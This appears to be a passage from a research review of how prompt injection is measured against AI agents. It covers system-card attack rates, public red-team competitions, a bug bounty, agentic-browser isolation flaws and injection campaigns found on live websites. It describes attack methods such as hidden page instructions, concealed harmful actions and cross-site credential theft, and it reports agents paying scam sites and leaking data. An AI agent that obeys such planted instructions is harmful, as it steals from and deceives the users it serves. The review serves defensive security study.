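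### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

Over-refusal is hardest to avoid when an attack looks like part of the task. Cui and colleagues' neutral prompt told agents to disregard on-screen messages unless the user's task clearly needed them. Any workable prompt needs such an exception, because an agent that ignored every on-screen instruction couldn't follow an installation guide or respond to a genuine password request. The agent must then judge what the task needs, and attackers try to mislead that judgment.

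In VPI-Bench, replying to emails was much riskier than summarising them. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how naturally an instruction to send something fits into answering mail.

Opus 4.5's caution with emailed scripts on OS-BLIND also depended on the context. When a script was part of a software project with a well-written guide, neither Opus 4.5 nor Sonnet 4.5 ever read it before running it. In other cases, Opus 4.5 understood the content and went ahead anyway. It forwarded abusive messages after reading them in full, and it wrote a trading guide for a site it had identified as a gambling platform. A prompt to look out for danger might help with the unread scripts, but the other cases required a change in what the model treats as harmful.

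SCOPE-Gen's training pairs avoid the hardest version of this problem because the task never depends on the hazard, so the agent can always ignore it. In the photo program example, however, the agent needs directions from the same thread that contains the attacker's instruction. Training data for this case would need pairs of pages with similar directions, one set legitimate and the other harmful, so that the agent couldn't succeed by ignoring all of them or by following all of them. Tests have the same gap, though Seip and colleagues took a step towards filling it when they attacked their own defence with phishing-style emails of a kind that RedTeamCUA and WASP lack.

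### A comparison that would test both defences

None of these studies shows whether a safety prompt still helps after fine-tuning, or whether either defence still works when the attacker can adapt. To find out, testers could make four versions of one agent: one with no added defence, one with a safety prompt, one with fine-tuning, and one with both. They could then run fixed and adaptive attacks against each version.

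The testers would have to make the same number of attempts per scenario throughout, so they would repeat the fixed attacks without revising them. The adaptive attacker would start over on each version, with the full text of the prompt and a description of the fine-tuning. The training data would exclude at least one type of attack and at least one surface, such as email or shared documents. Saban's results with skill files show why the surface matters. For each version, the testers would record how often the attacker reached the goal and how often the agent completed the user's task, with and without an attack.

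The results of Hashmi and colleagues suggest that, as another control, the versions without safety training should get the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks, because this training alone can improve performance under attack. To also test whether the training attacker needs to keep learning, a study could use a control from *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains one defender against an attacker with fixed weights and another against an attacker that continues to update.

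Let s₀ be the attack success rate with no defence, s_P the rate with the prompt and s_F the rate with fine-tuning. If each defence reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the rate with both will be

s_PF = s_P × s_F / s₀.

If attacks succeed 60% of the time with no defense, 30% with the prompt alone and 20% with the training alone, the formula predicts 10% with both. A result near 20% would mean that the prompt adds nothing to the training, perhaps because both stop the same attacks. To have an 80% chance of telling 10% from 20%, testers would need about 200 scenarios per combination if they used a different set for each. Using the same scenarios throughout would usually reduce that number. Ding and colleagues and Liao and colleagues each tested prompts on 50 tasks.

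Published studies of computer use and web agents fill only part of the design:

| Added defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many studies, including Liao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues on desktops, Syros and colleagues on the web, Jin and colleagues on phones |
| Safety prompt | Ding and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, Cui and colleagues | Empty |
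| Fine-tuning | Kang and colleagues | In part: Hashmi and colleagues, on simulated webpages |
| Both | Empty as a controlled comparison | Empty |

The closest evidence on safety prompts under adaptive attack comes from agents that call software functions, where the prompt defense Spotlighting failed almost completely on one model and partially protected another. In Hashmi and colleagues' evaluation of fine-tuning, attackers watched the agent and chose when to insert a notice, but they could insert only one per run and could not revise it after a failure. Anthropic has tested its trained models against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, but has not published results for the same models without the training.

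Tests on commercial models do not clearly separate the rows of the table. Claude and Operator already had safety training when researchers added prompts to them, so those results belong under "both", with no untrained version for comparison. Outsiders can't remove that training, so an open model is the practical choice. Kang and colleagues have released their training data and models, which another group could use to build the fine-tuned versions. With 200 scenarios and up to ten attempts in each of the eight combinations, the comparison would take at most 16,000 runs under attack, plus the runs without an attack.

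## Developers' own measurements

Outside researchers usually test models that are months old, and most can afford only a handful of attempts per scenario. Developers can attack a model before its release, hire professionals to do it and allow hundreds of attempts. But they also choose the scenarios, the attacker and which results to publish. Anthropic's system cards give unusually detailed figures on prompt injection, which vary greatly with test conditions.

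When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5's browser defences, it still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Its system card for that model reported adaptive tests separately for each surface. The newer cards cover coding, software tools, computer use through a GUI, and browsing. For most of these surfaces, they give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, with and without safeguards.

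Anthropic uses programs it calls probes to inspect what a webpage or tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

### Two hundred attempts on Opus 4.6

Anthropic released its system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in a GUI succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model was using extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before it acts. The last two rates equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later computer use tests have 14 scenarios, so this test probably had only 14 as well.

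Without safeguards, the attacker failed in about three of the 14 scenarios even after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 98% of scenarios by the 20th attempt and in practically all of them by the 200th. The scenarios where the attacker failed may still be vulnerable, since attacks with a 1.8% chance of success per attempt could plausibly fail 200 times in a row. With safeguards, the attacker failed in about six scenarios, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

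In these results, an attacker with more attempts and better methods than Saban's audit used succeeded against Opus 4.6. The audit's handwritten browser attacks never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation.

### Computer use from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic tests computer use with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers, and is allowed 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The table combines results from the July 2026 card for Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1. All the models used extended thinking.

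| Model | Card | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | September | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | September | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
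| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 clearly resisted this attacker better than Opus 4.8 did. Which of the two newest models did better depends on whether one counts successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded five times in the September test, always in the same scenario. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. With only 14 scenarios, success in two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 43% of similar scenarios.

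These results are for Fable 5.1. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The probes made little difference in computer use. They lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11% on Opus 4.8 and did not change it on Fable 5.1. The reduction was proportionally much larger in coding, where the probes cut the rate on Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but hostile instructions may be harder to detect in screenshots than in text.

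The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left thinking switched on. In July, Anthropic had reported that 0.39% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without thinking, in one scenario. After the correction, it reported 3.57%, in four scenarios. A customer who had turned thinking off would have faced about nine times the risk that the July card indicated.

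Thinking does not always help, though. In the July browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.8% without it.

### The zero in the browser

The July card includes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. That result holds only with auto mode switched on.

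| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8. But auto mode reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios for Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, so the result of zero for Opus 5 is due more to auto mode than to the new model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.8%, if the scenarios are independent and real attacks resemble them.

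Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. The card gives results for no safeguards, which no Cowork customer has, and for auto mode, which only some have, but not for the probes alone. Customers without auto mode can therefore tell only that the risk is probably between zero and 11 in 129 scenarios.

It is also doubtful that the attacks were adaptive in the sense used here. Anthropic called the browser test an "internal adaptive evaluation" in July, but no longer called it adaptive in September, by which time it had 110 scenarios. Anthropic explained that testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and then run them against the newer models, which therefore faced fixed attacks. Anthropic also doesn't mention revising the attacks to get past auto mode. If the July attacks were developed the same way, the zero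 result shows that auto mode stops good attacks that nobody had designed to beat it.

Anthropic's testers, with ten attempts and no safeguards in place, succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7% of their scenarios. In an outside test, the *BrowseSafe++* attacks succeeded against the same model on 30.66% of browser tasks within 64 attempts. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, attackers and attempt limits all differed, but the gap suggests how much these conditions matter.

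Results can also differ between Anthropic's own cards. Without injection safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of 129 browser scenarios in July, while attacks on Fable 5, the same model, succeeded in 18 of 110 in September. Even if attacks had succeeded in all 19 of the scenarios missing from the September test, 52 of July's successes would have remained. Something else about the test must have changed, and the September card doesn't identify it.

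### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

In coding, Anthropic's cards provide a nearly controlled comparison of a weaker and a stronger attacker. Gray Swan first trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and ran it on the newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. It then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The September card reports results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with thinking enabled.

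| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |

Replacing the older attacker with a stronger one raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. It also changed how the four models ranked by resistance. Opus 5 fell from second to last without probes, and Fable 5.1 rose from third to first with them.

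With probes on, 18.21% of the stronger attacker's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. A developer could truthfully report the attack success rate as either 18% or 100%, depending on whether it counted attempts or scenarios.

Anthropic describes this as a "highly permissive threat model" and a stress test. The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on, so the 90% rate doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But the older attacker had the same advantage, and its low success rates made the models look much safer. Anthropic plans to make the stronger version its main coding test, so the next system cards will probably show higher rates even if the models have improved.

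Something similar seems to have happened before. VentureBeat reported a 0% success rate across 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in coding. In the July card, the attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking and 38 without. Opus 4.8 might be more vulnerable, but a harder test is the more likely explanation.

### When an older model answers

Some of Anthropic's newer models run with classifiers that check for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a request triggers the hacking classifier, Opus 4.8 answers instead of the newer model. Anthropic included these fallbacks in its injection tests for the first time in September. The results are closer to what customers experience, but they now reflect more than one model.

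In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, so Fable 5.1's 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, and neither did any of the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. These results are encouraging but may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the best attacks.

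The same attacker did better against Opus 5 in September than in July, probably because requests were now falling back to Opus 4.8. With thinking on and no probes, it succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios in July and 27 in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in this test, and the attacker succeeded against it in seven of the 40 scenarios both times.

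The browser test shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. An older model answered in 16% of the attempts, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was therefore about 12% when an older model answered and just under 1% when Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic checked the successes by hand and judged them all to be in low-severity scenarios. A protection against misuse for hacking had made the product more vulnerable to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction.

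### The shared Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark to compare its models with rivals' models, which a developer's private test can't do. Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases.

The July version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan took its 1,130 attacks from a public competition, keeping those that worked on many models. Because these attacks already existed, the benchmark is a fixed test with repeated attempts, not an adaptive one. In September it grew to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

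| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | – | – | 9.2% |

An attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were more vulnerable than Sol, with attack success rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. The test conditions, if anything, favoured the other companies' models, because Gray Swan tested them as the public can use them, possibly with safeguards, while the Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

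If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, so its failures must cluster in certain scenarios.

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July (2.0%) and September, although the model was the same. The new scenarios and attacks may have been harder, and the September runs included fallbacks. On the September version of the benchmark, the rate for Opus 5 was nearly five times the rate for Fable 5.1 (1.0%). Comparing Fable 5.1 with the July figure for Opus 5 would make the difference look only twofold.

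Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in computer use, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. For operators of computer use agents, the 4.1% figure is therefore more relevant than the overall rate of 1.0%.

A model's rank on this benchmark poorly predicts its results on other tests. At its release, Mythos 5 had the best result that Anthropic had seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and in July it scored 2.6%, second only to Opus 5. But in the July browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the scenarios. Sonnet 5 scored 5.9% on the benchmark, slightly worse than Opus 4.8, but was the most resistant model in the browser test.

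Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That was true on the benchmark and in computer use, but in the same card Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates in coding and in the browser without safeguards. Anthropic itself claimed only that Opus 5 was its most robust Opus model.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's December 2025 announcement on the Atlas browser included no attack success rates for either the model alone or the finished product, so there is nothing to compare with Anthropic's browser results. OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted.

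Google's most informative figures come from the study by Kurakin and colleagues, in which Gemini 4 Argon's attacks on itself succeeded in up to 34% of scenarios. That test was more adaptive than Anthropic's browser test because the attackers learned from the target as they went. But it used function calls and no external safeguards, so it didn't measure how well the model resists attacks in a GUI or how much the safeguards add, the two things a Gemini customer would most want to know about computer use.

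These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies. Argon's 34% came from one of the strongest automated attackers yet published, while the 2.0% for Opus 5 came from 15 tries with old attacks. Opus 5 failed in every scenario under its own stronger coding attacker. The models also change quickly. *ANGLER* tested newer models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol resisted slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, the reverse of their order on Gray Swan's benchmark.

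### Training on the tester's methods

A developer that pays for a test can also train its next model on the results. If the same attacker then succeeds less often, the new model may only have learned to resist that attacker's usual methods. Anthropic states that its browser scenarios never appear in training, but it makes no such statement in its account of the Shade scenarios or the Gray Swan benchmark.

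The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% on Opus 5 could mean that the model had learned to resist the older attacker's style, or that the new attacker is much better. An independent tester could separate the two explanations with a third attacker about as strong as the old one. If the third attacker did much better than the old one on recent models but no better on early ones, familiarity with the old attacker's style would be the likelier cause.

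Gray Swan removes one related bias from its benchmark. Models that served as targets in its competitions tend to do worse against the attacks from those competitions, because participants tailored the attacks to them. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason. In September, it stopped reporting results for models that had been targets. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes some older models.

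Announcements tend to be less precise than system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card released the same day reports that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" on every injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some situations.

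### The cost of the safeguards

Anthropic's July and September cards report how often injection attacks succeed with the probes and auto mode, but not how often these safeguards interrupt legitimate work or how many of the users' tasks the agent still completes, which operators also need to know. In the retests by Nasr and colleagues, the detector that stopped the most attacks also cut task completion by nearly half. Auto mode may be far more selective, but the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't show that it is, because a version that blocked half of a user's ordinary clicks could have produced the same result.

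## Human competitions and attacks on deployed products

Developers also pay people to attack their agents. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Opus 4.5's browser defences that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". Public competitions recruit hundreds of people for this work, and independent security researchers attack finished products, including the safeguards that many laboratory tests leave out. Neither gives a reliable measure of risk, because the attackers choose their targets and when to stop.

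### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest on the platform of Gray Swan, the company that makes Shade. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved software tools, 15 involved coding and eight involved computer use. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

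Participants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could revise their text after watching the agent respond. Gray Swan had asked developers to turn off external filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but this holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants.

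In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count. The organisers added this rule because users tend to read only the agent's final reply rather than search a long record of its actions. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the compromised agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and a language model graded the final reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, so the concealment rule did not apply to them.

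Of 271,588 distinct attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants saw how the agent responded before deciding which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, and 12.8% of these succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37.

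In computer use, 3.13% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for software tools and 2.51% for coding. Gemini's rate in computer use was 16.2%. Opus 4.5's was 1.1%, nearly twice its rate with software tools. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they were not tested in these scenarios. The agents worked on simple, purpose-built web pages, such as booking systems and approval dashboards, so the results are weak evidence about agents with access to a whole desktop and a terminal.

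The concealment rule made the safest models look even safer. When Gemini carried out the harmful action, its reply also met the concealment criteria about 53% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in about 2%. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the competition's measure, but only about eight times as vulnerable if visible harm also counts. Users can react to an attack they see, but a payment or deletion may be irreversible by then.

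### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may explain part of the pattern. Some of the 44 attacks may have succeeded against several weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus 4.5. In either case, a test set collected from weak models can make a strong model look almost immune.

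An attack that succeeded in the contest was not necessarily reliable, because the organisers ran each attack only once per model. When they later repeated the successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked against the Claude and GPT models at least half the time, but not every time.

### What human attackers add, and what prizes reward

Human competitions produce varied attacks, and occasionally one participant finds an attack that works across many scenarios and models. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An automated attacker that starts afresh on every scenario would have to rediscover such an attack each time. Attacks found by people can also improve later automated tests. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models, and gave the full data to the British and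 American government institutes.

The advantage of people over programs is harder to measure. In the contest by Nasr and colleagues, hundreds of people together beat one automated search, but most of the few individuals who attempted every scenario did not beat it alone. Automated attackers have also improved since Anthropic's 2025 comparison.

Prizes attract many people who try a few attacks and leave, and a few experts who stay. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Competitions also miss criminals who would rather use a good attack than give it to a developer for a modest prize. Prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, but this excludes the participants' time, most of which was unpaid.

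The scoring rules also affect the rates. If someone finds a working attack on the 100th attempt and stops, the success rate is 1%. If they then send 100 slight variations of that attack and half of them work, the rate rises to 25.5%, although the agent is no weaker. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but a copy with one changed word would still count as a new attack. Conversely, someone who gives up on a difficult model after 50 failures lowers its rate, even though the 51st attempt might have worked.

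Some evidence suggests that uneven effort did not determine the ranking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace until the contest ended, so participants had not run out of working attacks.

Comparisons between years are less useful. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4%. The 2026 rate was almost the same, at 3.2%, but the models, tasks and participants had changed and the new contest required concealment, so the two rates can't show whether agents had become safer.

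### A live bug bounty

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a bug bounty, which pays people for each weakness they find. Anthropic had held its first for Opus 4.8. In the Sonnet 5 bounty, expert attackers competed for one week on Gray Swan's platform in 11 new scenarios, three of them in computer use. They did not know which models they were attacking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which removed the incentive to resubmit an attack that worked.

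| Model | All scenarios | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | – |

These rates are shares of attempts, so 0.07% means roughly one success in 1,400 attempts. Somebody therefore beat both of the best models in computer use within a week. The rates do not show how many of the three scenarios had a successful attack.

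Although the bounty was live, participants attacked models in test scenarios, not Anthropic's finished products. As in the shared Gray Swan benchmark, the other companies' models may have had safeguards while Claude had none, so the comparison may understate Claude's advantage.

In Anthropic's July card, Shade succeeded in 7.14% of its computer use attempts on Opus 4.8, about a hundred times the human rate in the bounty. The two rates can't be used to compare Shade's skill with an expert's, because Shade attacked different scenarios. The bounty's rules also stopped people from reusing an attack that worked, and Anthropic describes no such rule for Shade.

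### Seven browsers and an old protection

Tests of a model alone miss what a misled agent can reach in a finished product. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. It protects a bank account open in one tab from a hostile page in another, and an email page from an advertisement embedded in it. An agent that can read everything the user sees may carry information from one site to another despite this policy.

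In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers and browser assistants in January and February 2026. They asked what would happen if an injection succeeded, and did not try to find the most effective one. The table shows what each agent could read.

| Product | Content embedded from another site | Open tabs from other sites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
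| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With the user's permission |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

On Atlas, the researchers showed that one site could steal data from another. Chrome, Claude and Comet met the conditions for a similar attack, but the researchers did not carry one out. In these four products, the protection between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection, so an attack success rate that looks low in a benchmark can matter a great deal. The attack also depends on whether the sensitive site can be displayed inside another page, which many sites block.

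Firefox was the most restrictive. Its assistant received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button. An attacker can't extract data that the agent never receives, however the injection is worded, but such an assistant also can't do much for its user. For some other products, the researchers could not tell whether the software blocked access or the model declined to use it. If the model declined, a more persuasive injection might still succeed.

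According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Google, Microsoft and Brave had productive discussions with them, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had no end-to-end prompt injection attack. This is a fair objection to using the demonstration as evidence of how easily injections succeed against Atlas, but it does not address the researchers' main point that the browser offers little further protection once an injection works.

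*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports demonstrations of data theft on products. It does not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate a disclosure. The firm's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the agents.

### Product disclosures and fixes

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that a malicious webpage could lead six agentic browsers and plugins to copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six complied and none flagged the theft. The credentials were a harmless text file, so nobody lost anything.

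| Product | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI fixed the problem |
| Claude's browser extension | Anthropic attempted a fix, which failed |
| Perplexity Comet | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | No response |

LayerX showed that the attack can work on all six products it tested, but this does not establish how often attempts succeed. It is unclear whether OpenAI's fix stops reworded versions of the attack. LayerX recommended measures that depend less on recognising an attack, such as asking the user before the agent reads from a logged-in account and letting users limit what the agent can access.

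Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that in August Zenity Labs compromised Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a compromised page, and some vendors declined to patch. Edge is on the list even though its assistant had been one of the more restricted in the Washington study.

Some weaknesses lie outside the model. In July, Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension did not verify that a click came from the user. Training a model to resist injections would not fix this flaw, and a benchmark that tests agents with planted text would not detect it.

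### Injection attempts on live websites

To find out what attackers are already doing outside of demonstrations, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion webpages a month, and published the results in April 2026. A program looked for well-known injection phrases, Gemini classified the matches, and people checked the remaining cases. Most matches were harmless material about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles.

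The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or instructions meant to guide AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's computer if an agent had followed them. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and it found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

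The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the absolute increase could be small. The scan also left out most social media and searched for known phrases, so it would tend to miss attackers who had learned to avoid those phrases.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, a site posed as software documentation and told agents to pay about $3 for a licence. The site's operator had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. In the second, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat it as the genuine one.

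Zscaler tested the payment site on an agent running 26 different models, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid. Two models accepted the DeBank imitation as legitimate, each under different conditions, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. This suggests that giving an agent a trusted reference before asking it to judge a page is a practical defence.

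These tests only partly apply to computer use agents. Both sites hid instructions in the page's code, where an agent that reads the code could encounter them but a person or an agent that works only from screenshots would not. The payment site also displayed its fraudulent demand on the visible page, so a screenshot-based agent could still fall for the scam that targeted human visitors.

Criminals are also selling programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and webpages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes underground advertisements for these tools, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample files. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking AI systems while deceiving people still works so well.

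### A weakness, an attempt and a loss

Incident reports often mix up three claims: that an agent can fail, that someone has tried to make it fail, and that a victim has lost something.

| Report | Weakness demonstrated | Real attempt observed | Loss confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Yes, on Atlas | No | No |
| LayerX, in Mascellino | Yes, on six products | No | No |
| Google | Not tested | Yes | No |
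| Zscaler | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes | No |
| Proofpoint | Not tested | Tools for sale | No |

The Zscaler case shows how an attempted attack can later be reported as a financial loss. The payments to the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a human visitor. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated. Incident counts based on such databases need to be checked against the original reports.

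Even confirmed losses would not show how often attacks succeed, because nobody publishes how many times agents encounter hostile pages. Ten thefts could come from a thousand encounters or from ten million. Researchers also publicise the attacks that worked, so a list of disclosures makes products look weaker than they are in ordinary use. But victims may never notice a well-hidden attack, and companies may keep quiet about the ones they find, which would make products look safer than they are. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

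An incident can still show that an attack is possible. If a company claims that its browser never sends data from one site to another, one reproducible demonstration of such a transfer refutes the claim. The demonstration can also show which safeguard failed and where to add another.

### Have real attackers adapted?

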